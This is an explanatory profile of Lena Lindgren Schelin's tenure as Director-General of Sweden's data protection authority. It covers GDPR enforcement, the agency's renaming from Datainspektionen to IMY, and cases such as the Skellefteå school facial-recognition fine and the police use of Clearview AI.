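# Lena Lindgren Schelin, head of Sweden's data protection authority from 2018 to 2023

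## Her career and the office of Director-General

Lena Lindgren Schelin is a Swedish jurist and public official who led Sweden's data protection authority from 1 March 2018 until 1 September 2023, when she became head of the Swedish Coast Guard. Her title at the authority was Director-General (*generaldirektör*), the usual one for the head of a Swedish government agency. The authority was called Datainspektionen until 1 January 2021, when it became Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), in English the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection. Eric Leijonram has led it since October 2024.

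She took office twelve weeks before the GDPR began to apply, and her five and a half years at the authority roughly coincided with the law's first five years. This EU law gave the authority most of its present work and its power to issue fines.

### The GDPR and the authorities that enforce it

The General Data Protection Regulation governs the handling of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, such as a name, a patient record, a photograph or a log of someone's movements. The EU adopted it in spring 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. As a regulation, it directly binds people and organisations in every member state, although national parliaments may add their own rules on certain points. In Sweden it replaced the Personal Data Act of 1998.

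Any organisation that handles personal data must have one of six legal grounds for doing so, among them consent, a contract, a legal duty and a task in the public interest. It may collect only what its purpose requires and must keep the data secure. If data leak in a way that may put people at risk, it has 72 hours to notify the authority. Individuals can ask to see what an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected and in some circumstances have the data erased. In an interview for *GDPR* (2018), an article from TechSverige, the trade association of Sweden's technology companies, Lindgren Schelin said the "whole backbone" of the regulation was that individuals now had stronger rights. A few months later, in her foreword to the agency's annual report, Datainspektionen's *Årsredovisning 2018*, she added the law's other purpose, which is to provide uniform protection across the EU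 so that data can move freely between member states and differences in national law do not hamper trade.

Each EU country must have at least one supervisory authority, an independent public body that enforces the regulation. A case typically begins with a complaint, a report of a leak or the authority's own decision to investigate. The authority can demand documents and explanations and can enter premises. If it finds a breach, it can issue a reprimand, order the organisation to change what it does, or forbid the processing. It can also impose an administrative fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sweden has set a much lower ceiling, 10 million kronor, for its own public bodies. The organisation can appeal to an administrative court. The authority also advises parliament and government on new legislation, and organisations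 on what the rules require of them.

The Swedish agency's remit is wider than the GDPR. A government ordinance of 19 April 2018, *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2007:975) med instruktion för Datainspektionen*, made it the supervisory authority for both the GDPR and the separate EU directive on data in police and criminal justice work. The same ordinance made it responsible for supervising Sweden's use of several shared European databases, such as the Schengen information system, the visa register and the Eurodac fingerprint register. The agency also kept its older task of licensing and supervising debt collectors and credit reference companies. It was also required to take part in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's supervisory authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR.

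### An agency with a single head

Swedish ministries are small, and separate agencies do most of the state's daily work. *Utnämningspolitiken*, a government paper on appointments policy, describes this model as almost unique among comparable countries in western Europe. Under the constitution, neither ministers nor parliament may tell an agency how to decide an individual case. The GDPR also bars members of data protection authorities from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. The government retains the power to choose who leads the agencies.

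The government also chooses the form of leadership. Under the *Myndighetsförordning (2007:515)*, the general ordinance on government agencies, a single head, a board or a decision-making committee may lead an agency, and whoever leads it answers to the government for its work. Datainspektionen had a single head, as does IMY. Swedish calls this type of agency an *enrådighetsmyndighet*, roughly an agency under sole rule.

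Lindgren Schelin led the authority without a board. The head of a single-head agency is solely responsible for its work, according to *Statliga skolmyndigheter* (2018), the report of a government inquiry into the school agencies (2017 års Skolmyndighetsutredning). This is the most common form of agency in Sweden. In a 2014 count cited by the inquiry, 131 of 218 agencies had a single head, 32 had a board and 55 had a committee. Governments have thought the form suitable for work that is closely regulated by law or consists largely of routine cases. They have preferred boards for agencies that hand out large sums or strongly affect businesses and municipalities. A data protection authority arguably fits both descriptions, since it applies a detailed statute and can order a company or a city to change how it operates. The inquiry also noted that agencies with similar work often have different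 forms, and that a board can be valuable when an agency has to make difficult or unpopular decisions.

She had an advisory council, or *insynsråd*, which the Director-General chairs and whose number of members the government sets. The council observes and advises, but the Director-General alone makes the decisions. IMY's *Organisation*, a page from January 2026, lists members of parliament, a police lawyer, a university researcher and officials from other agencies on the current council.

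As Director-General, Lindgren Schelin was responsible for the agency's decisions, but not every decision was a statement of her own opinion. The agency had tens of thousands of cases a year, too many for any head to weigh personally.

Under the ordinance of April 2018, the government appoints the head for at least four years and may extend the appointment. The GDPR prescribes the same minimum to protect the regulator's independence, since a head whose job came up for renewal every year would have reason to please those who renew it. Lindgren Schelin was appointed and took office before the ordinance took effect on 25 May 2018. She stayed about eighteen months longer than the minimum. Whether the government gave her a longer first term or extended a shorter one is undocumented.

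### Before 2018

The public record contains little detail about her earlier career. OpenSanctions, a database that covers public office-holders as well as people under sanctions, lists her as a Swedish jurist and official born in 1969. The entry comes from Wikidata, which volunteers edit, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond this basic description. "Jurist" in Sweden normally implies a law degree, but where and when she earned hers is undocumented.

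The best source on her working life is the government's short summary from 2023, which the trade news site Nordic Defence Sector reported when she moved to the Coast Guard. According to the government, she had held various leadership positions in the judiciary and in public administration, including at the Swedish Economic Crime Authority and the Swedish Schools Inspectorate. The summary includes no titles or dates, so the order of the two posts is uncertain. "Judiciary" probably does not mean that she was a judge. The Swedish term behind it is likely *rättsväsendet*, the justice system as a whole, and the Economic Crime Authority is a body of prosecutors and investigators who deal with offences such as tax crime and accounting fraud.

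The Schools Inspectorate, where she worked earlier, is closer to the data protection authority she later led. It checks that schools comply with the Education Act, reviews their quality and decides on permits for new independent schools. Both are inspecting agencies with the same legal form, which the school inquiry described as a single head with an advisory council. Her level at the Inspectorate is unclear.

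Her predecessor, Kristina Svahn Starrsjö, had a different career path. According to the Supreme Administrative Court, she took her law degree at Stockholm University in 1985, served in the courts, and headed the Ministry of Justice's division for constitutional law from 2006 to 2013. She was then Director-General of Datainspektionen until 2017, when she became a justice of the Supreme Administrative Court. At least two months passed between her departure and Lindgren Schelin's first day, and the acting head during that time is undocumented.

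### The agency she took over

Datainspektionen grew from 57 employees at the start of 2018 to 87 by December, while its open cases rose from just over 50 to just over 4,000.

The caseload had grown much faster than the staff. Datainspektionen registered more than 25,000 incoming cases in 2018, against 7,993 the year before. Based on the number of employees at the end of each year, that is about 140 cases per person in 2017 and almost 290 in 2018. The agency itself pointed out that the two years are hard to compare exactly, because during 2018 it introduced a new digital case system and changed how it registered cases. Many submissions it now counted as complaints would earlier have been recorded as e-mail questions. The 2017 figure includes 5,158 such e-mails to make the years more comparable, but the difficulty remains. The inflow clearly rose steeply, however, peaking around 25 May, when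 the GDPR began to apply, and settling somewhat in the autumn.

The government had funded the agency's growth before Lindgren Schelin took office. In 2017 it raised the annual grant by 30 million kronor, and the grant for 2018 came to 85.3 million. She had to spend the money quickly. The agency hired 49 people in 2018, but its staff grew by only 30, so about 19 left. Data protection lawyers were in demand everywhere that year. By December, 70 per cent of the staff, including managers, had been there for less than eighteen months. During the spring, about thirty employees worked from other premises for four months while builders made room for the new staff.

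At the end of the year, officials were still processing notifications of data leaks on paper, a slow method for a task that the new law had just created. The agency's planned online services were not running. More than twenty of the new recruits had started only in the autumn, too late to visibly reduce the backlog.

In the year it gained the power to fine, the agency devoted about 90 per cent of its resources to the data protection reform. Guidance and other outreach took roughly 60 per cent of the total, through a new website, an enquiry service and more than 80 courses, seminars and lectures. New duties under the reform took about 20 per cent, while supervision, which involved inspecting organisations, and European cooperation took about 5 per cent each. The agency concentrated on guidance because companies and public bodies faced rules that no court had yet interpreted, and some of the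 Swedish legislation meant to complement the GDPR was still missing. It acknowledged that this had delayed some of its supervision of debt collection and credit reporting.

Lindgren Schelin took a more cheerful view in her foreword than these figures suggest, writing that stricter law, a larger remit and fast growth had created "positive energy", though she acknowledged that conditions had at times been bewildering for the staff. Elsewhere in the report the agency likened the change to building an entirely new authority, and the figures support the comparison. In the autumn she had all employees work out a new strategy together, partly over two days in October. They chose a secure information society as their vision, and their goal for 2021 was to be a well-known agency that enjoyed great trust.

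### The agency she left, and the Coast Guard

When the government announced her move in 2023, she described "fantastic years" in which the agency had grown and built a robust organisation, and she praised her colleagues' commitment to a "secure and sustainable information society", close to the wording of 2018. This is her own assessment, and it is hard to find a figure to check it against. IMY had about 160 employees in January 2026, most of them lawyers, nearly twice the number at the end of her first year. However, she had left more than two years earlier, and some of the increase may have come after her departure.

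The post had no permanent holder for about thirteen months, from September 2023 until Leijonram took it up in October 2024. Who ran IMY in the interim is undocumented. Leijonram came from the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority, where he had been chief legal counsel, and had earlier led a government inquiry on biometrics.

The Coast Guard is a civilian agency that carries out maritime surveillance and rescue at sea. When he announced her appointment, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, the minister for civil defence, spoke of a "new and challenging era" for the agency. Her office there is legally much the same as the one she left at IMY. The Director-General answers to the government for the agency's efficiency, legality and use of public money, according to the Swedish Coast Guard's *Management* page. She is now also ultimately responsible for ships and aircraft. As at IMY, she chairs an advisory council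 without decision-making powers. Its members include the police, customs and the Maritime Administration, according to the Swedish Coast Guard's *Advisory council* page.

During her time at the Swedish Coast Guard, tension has grown in the Baltic Sea over damage to undersea cables and the "shadow fleet" of ageing, often poorly insured tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. The agency has received new assignments from the government, a larger budget and more staff, and has been strengthening its vessels' ability to defend themselves. In an agency statement on these plans, Lindgren Schelin said that a new strategy would help it prioritise better in "an altered global situation". She still held the post in July 2026.

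## The change of name from Datainspektionen to IMY

The agency Lindgren Schelin took over had been called Datainspektionen since its founding in 1973. It became Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY) on 1 January 2021, and in 2026 it asked the government to change its name again.

Datainspektionen means "the Data Inspectorate". IMY's full name joins three words: *integritet*, *skydd* (protection) and *myndighet* (authority). *Integritet* is short here for *personlig integritet*, which means personal privacy. English versions of Swedish texts often translate it as "integrity", which is misleading because the English word usually means honesty. The abbreviation IMY takes its letters from *integritet* and *myndighet*.

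The old name dated from when the agency's main job was to license computerised registers of people. Sweden abolished the licences in 1998, and the agency turned to giving advice and checking that organisations followed the law.

### The inquiry and the government's decision

In December 2014 the government ordered an inquiry into whether a single agency should supervise all handling of personal data, a task that Datainspektionen shared with several others. Anna Skarhed, the Chancellor of Justice, led the inquiry, called Utredningen om tillsynen över den personliga integriteten. In her report, *Ett samlat ansvar för tillsyn över den personliga integriteten* (2016), she advised against giving the whole task to one agency. She also considered whether a new name would make Datainspektionen's central role clearer.

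The inquiry considered three names: Dataskyddsmyndigheten (the Data Protection Authority), Integritetsmyndigheten (the Privacy Authority) and Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten. It acknowledged that the old name was perhaps old-fashioned and did not fully describe the agency's work. The best reason for a change would be to help people know where to take privacy questions or complaints, but the inquiry expected a new name to make the public less certain. The name Datainspektionen was well known in Sweden and abroad and resembled those of similar authorities in several European countries.

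The inquiry also found the old name more accurate. The agency supervised the handling of personal data, which is only one part of privacy protection, and some of its work had little to do with privacy. As supervisor of debt collectors, for example, it received daily complaints that a claim was groundless or too old to enforce. For these reasons, and because of the practical trouble and cost of a change, the inquiry advised keeping the name.

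The government decided otherwise and announced the new name in 2017, before Lindgren Schelin took office. The press release, *Datainspektionen blir Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten*, also included the extra 30 million kronor and a clearer role for the agency in giving support and advice. Much of the government's reasoning concerned digital services. It said Sweden needed to be able to handle and enable advanced information technology, such as artificial intelligence and algorithms that process large amounts of data, and that better advice on the rules would help companies and public bodies introduce new services while protecting privacy. The agency would also keep the government informed of developments affecting privacy and could suggest improvements to the law. The government planned to make the change in stages during 2018.

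### The agency's opinion of May 2018

The Ministry of Justice then set out the proposal in a memorandum and asked for comments. Datainspektionen replied on 18 May 2018, a week before the GDPR began to apply. Lindgren Schelin decided on the reply herself, after a workshop and comments from the staff. Hans-Olof Lindblom, the agency's chief lawyer, presented the matter to her. He had been an expert on the 2016 inquiry and, like its other experts, had supported its conclusions.

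This time the agency wanted a new name. In *Promemorian Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten* (2018), Datainspektionen agreed with the ministry that the old one could seem dated and no longer matched its task. "Inspection" left out the agency's growing work of advice and support. But the agency wanted to be called Dataskyddsmyndigheten and described the government's choice as "not optimal".

Some of the agency's objections were practical. It said that Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten was long, awkward and hard to pronounce, and would need a long English translation. It warned in particular that possible abbreviations could have associations that would damage its reputation, though it gave no examples. People contacting its enquiry service had already reacted badly to the name.

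The substantive objection was the same one the inquiry had made. The agency's remit was the processing of personal data, with camera surveillance as something of a special case, whereas *integritet* has several meanings and can include bodily integrity. *Dataskydd* was already widely used, including in the Swedish title of the GDPR, *dataskyddsförordningen*, and in *dataskyddsombud*, the Swedish term for a data protection officer. Denmark and Norway each had a Datatilsynet, and Datainspektionen called itself "the Swedish Data Protection Authority" abroad. If the government insisted on the word *integritet*, the agency preferred the shorter Integritetsmyndigheten or a name that combined privacy and data protection.

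The agency also disputed the ministry's view that a change of name would cost nothing extra. It said it could pay for the change within its budget, but that a new logo, new templates, a redesigned website and a campaign to make the name known would require considerable work.

### Why it took until 2021

The government used the name it had chosen, but made the change two years later than planned. The reason for the delay is undocumented. IMY's *Årsredovisning 2020*, the annual report for the year before the change, mentions only that the government had been announcing it for some years.

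The change required legislation. Parliament had to amend acts that mentioned Datainspektionen, including the secrecy act, whose new wording appears in Svensk författningssamling (2020), the official statute book. On the same day, 3 December 2020, the government issued an ordinance that put the new name in the agency's instructions. This work can hardly explain the delay, since it mostly consisted of replacing one word with another. When the agency asked for another name in 2026, the ministry drafted amendments to four acts within a month.

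The staff prepared the change almost entirely from home during the pandemic. They had to procure a new visual identity at short notice, adapt every digital system and plan how to archive Datainspektionen's records. This took up much of the agency's capacity for digital development, and other digital projects had to wait. In the same year Statskontoret, which evaluates Swedish public administration, had recommended that the data protection authority digitalise faster. The authority later put the cost of the name change at 3.3 million kronor.

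Organisations must generally tell people which authority supervises their use of personal data, so Mondaq's legal note for businesses, *The Swedish Data Protection Authority changes its name*, advised them to check their privacy policies and update the authority's name.

### What changed besides the name

The agency's powers and mission stayed the same. IMY stated in its annual report that it had kept Datainspektionen's mission, and the ordinance supports this. The ordinance required the renamed agency to protect people's fundamental rights and freedoms when others process their data, to make it easier for data to move within the EU, and to promote good practice in credit reporting and debt collection. The agency also had to supervise camera surveillance and report to the government every four years on privacy and new technology.

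The large changes had come in 2018 with the GDPR. That August the agency also received wider responsibility for camera surveillance and the task of supervising a new law on airline passenger data.

One change that was important for people with complaints did coincide with the new name. From the beginning of 2021, IMY planned to take some action on every complaint, often by opening an investigation. It had previously closed most complaints without action and used them mainly to decide which industries or technologies to inspect. Its European counterparts' demands for uniform handling and a judgment of the EU Court of Justice led to the change, which would have happened under the old name too.

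### Her case for the name

Lindgren Schelin connected the new name to the GDPR. In a statement quoted in DataEthics.eu's *Sweden Puts People First*, she said the law strengthens the rights of individuals and demands more of those who process their data. The new name, she said, therefore "signals more clearly" that the agency's main task is to protect privacy. In her foreword to the annual report, she also linked the name to sustainable digital development and to the agency's vision of a secure information society. She said that saying goodbye to Datainspektionen, "an old faithful servant", felt solemn and right.

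Her description of the GDPR is accurate but omits the free movement of data. Her account of the agency's main task also fits the ordinance, which puts the protection of people first. However, the ordinance refers to fundamental rights and freedoms in general, which include more than privacy. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant because of a database error has harmed that person even if nothing private has leaked.

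The argument is weakest where it moves from the agency's task to its name. It supports replacing Datainspektionen, which refers only to inspection, with a name that refers to protection. But Dataskyddsmyndigheten also refers to protection, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the new name, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten. In the opinion Lindgren Schelin signed in 2018, Datainspektionen had used the rights of individuals as an argument for Dataskyddsmyndigheten.

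In 2021 she compared the new name only with the old one, so she did not contradict herself. The government had already chosen the name by then, and the head of an agency has little to gain from publicly regretting it. There is no record of whether she had come to prefer it.

### The request for a third name

On 11 May 2026 her successor, Eric Leijonram, asked the government to rename the agency Dataskyddsmyndigheten. IMY's *Hemställan om namnbyte för Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten* (2026) notes that the agency had preferred this name all along and gives mostly the same reasons as in 2018: many privacy questions fall outside the agency's remit, the current name causes recurring misunderstandings, people may confuse IMY with other agencies, and the name stands out in European cooperation.

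The point about the remit is the strongest, because a name based on the remit is more useful to someone deciding where to send a complaint. "Privacy protection" describes the purpose of the agency's work, while "data protection" comes closer to describing what it can investigate. A person whose neighbour stares in through the window has a privacy problem, but IMY can do nothing about it because nobody is processing personal data. Other agencies share the purpose of protecting privacy. When the inquiry mapped the field in 2016, the Post and Telecom Authority supervised the confidentiality of electronic communications, and a commission, Säkerhets- och integritetsskyddsnämnden, checked how the police handled personal data.

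It also fits better now than it would have in 2021, when neither name would have covered the supervision of debt collectors. The Debt Collection Act now mentions the agency only in an obsolete transitional provision, which suggests that this task has gone elsewhere. The agency still supervises credit reference companies, but their business consists largely of handling personal data.

The evidence of misunderstandings is weaker. The agency gave no figures or examples, though its *About us* page has a heading for questions outside its remit. It also considered the current name not established enough to weigh heavily against a change, but cited no survey. The agency once miswrote its own name as Integritetsmyndigheten in the request, which gives some support to its earlier complaint that the full name is awkward.

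The risk of confusing IMY with another agency has grown. Säkerhets- och integritetsskyddsnämnden already had *integritetsskydd* ("privacy protection") in its name when the government chose the same word for Datainspektionen. The other agency has since become Myndigheten för säkerhet och integritetsskydd, so the two names now share *myndighet* ("authority") as well. In its reply to the government, *Dataskyddsmyndigheten* (2026), the other agency agreed that people could confuse the two.

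But some of the confusion comes from how the work is divided, which a new name will not change. The inquiry described two police registers that caused concern in the 2010s. The commission examined one from Skåne that covered several thousand people, most of them Roma, while Datainspektionen investigated another, known as the women's register. Either body could have taken either case, and to an outsider the choice could seem random. The government still says their responsibilities partly overlap.

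The agency is right about European usage. Its own practice supports this, since it introduces itself to English readers as "Sweden's data protection authority" before explaining what IMY stands for.

Lindgren Schelin's point about individuals' rights would still apply under a new name. Forum för Dataskydd, an association for data protection professionals, supported the new name in *Remissvar över promemorian Dataskyddsmyndigheten* (2026) because it reflects the agency's task and international usage. The association also insisted that the agency's ultimate aim must be to strengthen the protection of people's fundamental rights. It was more concerned about how the agency inspects than about the name. It argued that if inspectors examine one narrow question and pass over other obvious failings, organisations may take their silence for approval.

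### The proposal for 2027

The Ministry of Justice accepted the request in a memorandum, *Dataskyddsmyndigheten*, which it sent out for comment on 4 June 2026. It added that the agency's data protection work had grown since 2021 through new EU rules on matters such as health data and border control, and that the AI Act would extend it further. The ministry's main argument was that the new name would emphasise the agency's role as the central supervisory authority and make its responsibilities clearer to the public. It had made much the same argument for the name Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten in 2018.

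IMY's *Yttrande över Dataskyddsmyndigheten* (2026) endorsed the proposal later in June. Isof, the state institute for language and folklore, also supported it. In *Remiss av promemorian Dataskyddsmyndigheten* (2026), Isof wrote that a good name should be easy to remember, understand, write and pronounce, and recommended the abbreviation DSM. Polismyndigheten, the police authority, had no objections, while Justitiekanslern, the Chancellor of Justice, and FRA, the signals intelligence agency, had no comments. All three replies are entitled *Promemorian Dataskyddsmyndigheten* (2026).

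The change would take effect on 1 June 2027, the earliest date the agency thought feasible, and would cost at least a million kronor more than the previous one. Parliament would first have to amend the acts on credit information, criminal records, official secrecy, and radio and television. In November 2026 the agency was still using the name IMY, although a news item on its English home page called it "The Swedish Data Protection Authority".

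## Her views on privacy, innovation and AI, and the decisions that tested them

Lindgren Schelin believed that Sweden could digitalise quickly and still protect privacy, provided that organisations thought about privacy before they built anything. She set this out in an interview in autumn 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, and returned to it in her forewords to the agency's annual reports. She signed the forewords, but they are also official texts about the agency's achievements, so they are better evidence of her position as Director-General than of any private doubts.

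She mentioned AI in several of them, always as a technology that organisations were already using on personal data. She has no known statements about more advanced future systems or catastrophic risk from AI.

### Why she thought the GDPR need not stifle innovation

In October 2018 TechSverige asked her whether the GDPR might make companies too cautious to innovate. "I think the opposite," she answered. She understood that companies could find the requirements complicated, but hoped they would not see the law as a "wet blanket" over their business.

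She argued that a start-up gains a lot by building in privacy protection from the beginning. She gave no example, but a company that designs an app around data it has no right to collect, for instance, may have to rebuild the app when the authority objects. A company that collects less from the outset avoids this rework. This assumes that a lawful version of the product exists and works about as well.

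She also thought that companies could learn the rules. She said it was ultimately a question of knowledge, and that anyone driving innovation had to spend enough time understanding how to do it within the GDPR. The agency's experience the following year makes this look optimistic, because a small company could study hard and still not find an answer. Datainspektionen's *Årsredovisning 2019* describes interpreting the rules as one of the biggest challenges for organisations. The agency received more than 900 complicated written questions that year, and its backlog of them grew during the autumn. Lindgren Schelin wrote in her foreword that practically every supervisory case raised questions of principle, because so much of the law still lacked precedents.

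She also tried to calm fears about inspections. She said the agency would not go through everything in a business and examine "every little button you have pressed". Businesses had to show how they worked with the GDPR. She said one that had done its utmost to consider privacy, and had documented this well, had made a lot of progress, though she did not promise that it would escape a fine.

Svenskt Näringsliv, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, takes a much less favourable view of the GDPR. In its 2025 paper *Simplify the GDPR and the AI-act for a strong Europe*, Göran Gren and Carolina Brånby argued that the GDPR often prevents or seriously complicates AI development even when the risks to individuals are limited. Training an accurate model can require large amounts of personal data, although the developer has no interest in the individuals. Gren and Brånby wanted the law to make such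 training easier for developers who take steps to reduce the risks. They also considered the GDPR's limits on automated decisions about customers unjustifiably strict, and suggested regulating these decisions only through the AI Act, according to their level of risk.

Lindgren Schelin's argument does not really answer this objection. She was addressing a worry that companies would avoid things the law allows, whereas Gren and Brånby were complaining about things the law forbids or makes very difficult. A company cannot remove a prohibition by learning about it early. However, Gren and Brånby gave little evidence for their own case. They named no product that the GDPR had stopped and gave no figures, and they represent companies that would benefit from looser rules. Their proposal also relies on safeguards during training, which is close to what she meant by building in privacy. The two sides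 disagree about whether such safeguards should be enough to make the training lawful.

### AI and national security in her forewords

In her first foreword, to Datainspektionen's 2018 annual report, Lindgren Schelin wrote that AI and large amounts of data could help companies and public bodies find solutions that benefit society and improve people's lives. She wrote that this development would last only if people had "digital security", which she called a human right.

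She also linked privacy to the security of society, citing two scandals that came to light that year. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken data on more than 50 million Facebook users through a personality test and built psychological profiles for use in the American presidential campaign. Data on 500 million customers of the hotel chain Marriott had leaked over several years, in an attack that international media traced to the Chinese state. She wrote that states and the groups they support now posed the most serious cyber threat, and that the connection between privacy, data protection and society's security was therefore impossible to ignore.

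The Marriott case supports her argument well. A foreign intelligence service can use records of who stayed where, so measures that protect guests also protect the country. But privacy and security can conflict when a state wants to watch people to keep them safe, and her foreword did not discuss this. In its annual reports from 2019 onwards, the agency addressed the conflict in one sentence, saying it was confident that Sweden could have security without "unjustified" surveillance, but not specifying what surveillance would be justified.

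She returned to the subject in IMY's *Årsredovisning 2022*, after war had broken out in Europe and cyberattacks had increased. She wrote that data protection and cybersecurity urgently needed to reach the top management of every organisation.

Her warnings about technology grew stronger over the years. In the 2019 foreword she noted that three in four citizens were at least somewhat worried about how others used their data, but that legal protection had never been so strong. In IMY's 2020 annual report she wrote that AI, connected devices and biometric data were developing exponentially and that the risks to privacy were growing just as fast. She warned that the intrusion could become irreversible unless privacy was built into digital development. In IMY's *Årsredovisning 2021* she added that many organisations now had a more or less complete picture of people's lives, including their health,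 finances, movements and habits.

"Exponentially" is hard to defend as a description of the risk. Engineers can measure whether a chip's capacity doubles, but privacy risk has no comparable unit, and she cited no figures for it. The point about irreversibility is more convincing, especially for biometric data, because people can't replace their faces after a leak as they can a password.

Besides built-in privacy, she wanted a substantial rise in public knowledge, as she wrote in her foreword to IMY's survey *Digital integritet 2022* (2022). She called for particular attention to older people, who risked exclusion from digital life. She also wanted young people to know enough to protect themselves and to make competent demands on the services they used.

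### The authority's privacy report on 2020

Much of this came from *Integritetsskyddsrapport 2020*, the first of IMY's four-yearly reports to the government, submitted on 28 January 2021. The findings are IMY's, although Lindgren Schelin repeated several of them under her own name.

The government summarised and answered the report in a 2022 communication to parliament, *Utvecklingen på it-området när det gäller integritet och ny teknik*. According to this summary, IMY interviewed about ten experts and otherwise relied mainly on existing reports, research projects, news articles, earlier decisions and its own specialists. The report gave an informed overview of sixteen areas of technology but did not measure how much privacy people had lost.

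IMY expected connected devices to have some of the greatest effects in the coming years. Most people knew they left traces online, but sensors were extending the tracking to homes and cities. DataEthics.eu explained that these sensors could record sounds, movements and behaviour. Organisations were also collecting more biometric data, such as fingerprints and faces, and AI made it possible to analyse large quantities of all this data. IMY concluded that the risks would grow as fast as the technology unless someone took steps to reduce them. Lindgren Schelin included the same condition in her foreword.

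The report also found that EU supervisory authorities had by then issued fines in about 500 cases, and that most of the breaches concerned basic duties. For example, organisations had no legal ground for using the data or protected it poorly. This suggests that much of the harm a regulator could prevent in 2021 had little to do with advanced technology.

IMY's main recommendation was that Sweden should have a privacy policy with its own concrete goals, to match the government's investments in AI and open data. The policy should state how Sweden intended to reduce the risks of AI and biometrics. IMY also suggested an inquiry into whether and how far public bodies should use such high-risk technology, and wanted more public investment in research on technology that protects privacy. It asked for the means to work with Vinnova, the state innovation agency, on teaching innovators about data protection.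 IMY also said that the government should consider, in the longer term, letting it run a regulatory sandbox like the one Norway was already trying, in which the authority gives a chosen project in-depth guidance on the law.

The government replied in March 2022. It agreed that investments in innovation had to go together with protecting privacy, but rejected a separate policy area because privacy concerned almost every area of government. It said each area should develop its own expertise. This is reasonable, and IMY itself had wanted privacy integrated into digital policy and cybersecurity. But without separate goals, it is difficult to tell whether the government is making progress. The government said only that sandboxes could be important and that it would continue to follow developments.

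### Facial recognition at a school in Skellefteå

Datainspektionen had already ruled on biometric data in a case described in IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). Lindgren Schelin made the decision herself on 20 August 2019, after two of the agency's lawyers presented the case.

The trial took place at Anderstorps gymnasium, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden. For three weeks a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and a computer compared the pictures with previously registered images of their faces. The municipality's upper secondary board, which ran the trial, said teachers spent ten minutes per lesson taking attendance. It calculated that facial recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year, equivalent to the full ten minutes in each of more than 100,000 lessons.

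As precautions, the board had kept the computer offline in a locked cabinet, obtained explicit consent from the pupils' guardians, and let pupils opt out and have their attendance recorded in the usual way. Datainspektionen learned of the trial from the media and opened its investigation in February 2019.

Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019) first establishes that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects, so a trial must meet the same requirements as permanent use.

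The agency then rejected the consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be voluntary, which is doubtful when one party has much more power than the other, particularly if that party is a public body. Pupils depend on their school for grades, student aid and their chances of later study or work. Consent can still be valid for some things at school, such as photographs for a school catalogue. But the law requires schools to check attendance, and the attendance record matters a great deal to the pupil. The agency concluded that a pupil could not freely agree to this form of attendance control.

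The board also relied on its legal duty to follow up on absences. Datainspektionen accepted that this duty gives schools a legal ground for recording attendance in the normal way, but not for using biometric data. The GDPR treats such data as sensitive and generally forbids its use, and none of the exceptions applied.

Even valid consent would not have been enough, because the agency also found the method disproportionate. The school had used a camera on children in their everyday environment, for a purpose it could achieve in less intrusive ways. The board had argued that manual registration was sometimes wrong and that facial recognition was the best of the methods it tested. Datainspektionen quoted this argument but did not discuss the value of the accuracy or the time saved. Its conclusion is still persuasive, since a missed absence is a fairly small problem and there are many ways to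 improve an attendance register.

The board had also failed to assess the risks properly. In its written risk assessment, it concluded that the sensitive data needed no special assessment because consent, the law and the security measures were sufficient. It did not analyse the risks to the pupils' rights or whether the method was proportionate. It should also have consulted Datainspektionen before it started, but had not done so.

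The agency fined the board 200,000 kronor, 2 per cent of the maximum for a public body. It treated as aggravating factors that the case involved sensitive data about children in a position of dependence and that the board had acted intentionally. The short duration and the small number of pupils counted in the board's favour. Because the board was considering further use, the agency also issued a warning that this would probably be unlawful.

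Some observers thought the decision went too far. *Facial recognition*, on the lawyers' blog Panopticon, suggested that it should be possible to give valid consent to a school pilot like this one. Computer Weekly's *Sweden’s first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone* reported fears that the fine would make organisations more cautious about digital technology, but also support for the agency. The courts sided with Datainspektionen. According to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021), the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected an appeal in June 2021 and agreed that the consent was not voluntary. An appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court was still possible, but no ruling from that court is known.

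The case shows the limits of what Lindgren Schelin had told companies ten months earlier. The board had built in some protection from the start and documented its reasoning, yet neither the risk assessment nor the locked cabinet appears among the mitigating circumstances. Good security could not make up for choosing an unlawful method. Jan Melander, in *Sanktionsavgift för skola som använde ansiktsigenkänning*, was more sympathetic to the school and described its assessment as thorough, but thought it could have avoided the fine by consulting the agency first. That is probably true, although the trial would then probably not have gone ahead.

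### The police and Clearview AI

The police case concerned the conflict between security and privacy that her 2018 foreword had left out. Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of facial images from the internet. Its customers can upload a photograph of an unknown person and search for matches.

In February 2021 IMY fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor because employees had used the service unlawfully, some of them without authorisation. The police had processed biometric data without meeting the legal conditions and had not assessed the consequences for privacy. IMY applied the Criminal Data Act, Sweden's version of the EU directive on police data, because the GDPR does not cover this kind of police work.

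The police had a much weightier purpose than taking attendance, yet their fine was more than twelve times higher. But the people in Clearview's database had never been asked for permission, and most of them had nothing to do with any crime. The case was also partly about poor internal control, so it offers little guidance on whether the police may use facial recognition under clear rules.

### The first sandbox project

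IMY started a pilot sandbox in 2022, although the government had promised only to follow developments that year. In the first project, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to use federated learning to train a shared AI model without pooling their patient records. In this method, each care provider trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes.

This comes close to the built-in privacy that Lindgren Schelin had recommended in 2018. Some legal questions remain, because a model can sometimes reveal information about the people whose data it was trained on, and each provider still needs a legal basis for using its records. A hospital lawyer would have found few ready answers to these questions in the GDPR.

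In her foreword for 2022, Lindgren Schelin wrote that the pilot had taught the innovators and the authority a great deal. By then the agency was also publishing its legal position on questions that had neither precedents nor common European guidance. The weakness in her earlier argument was that companies cannot learn rules whose meaning nobody has settled, and these efforts responded to it. But a sandbox directly helps only a few projects, and others benefit only if the guidance also applies to them.

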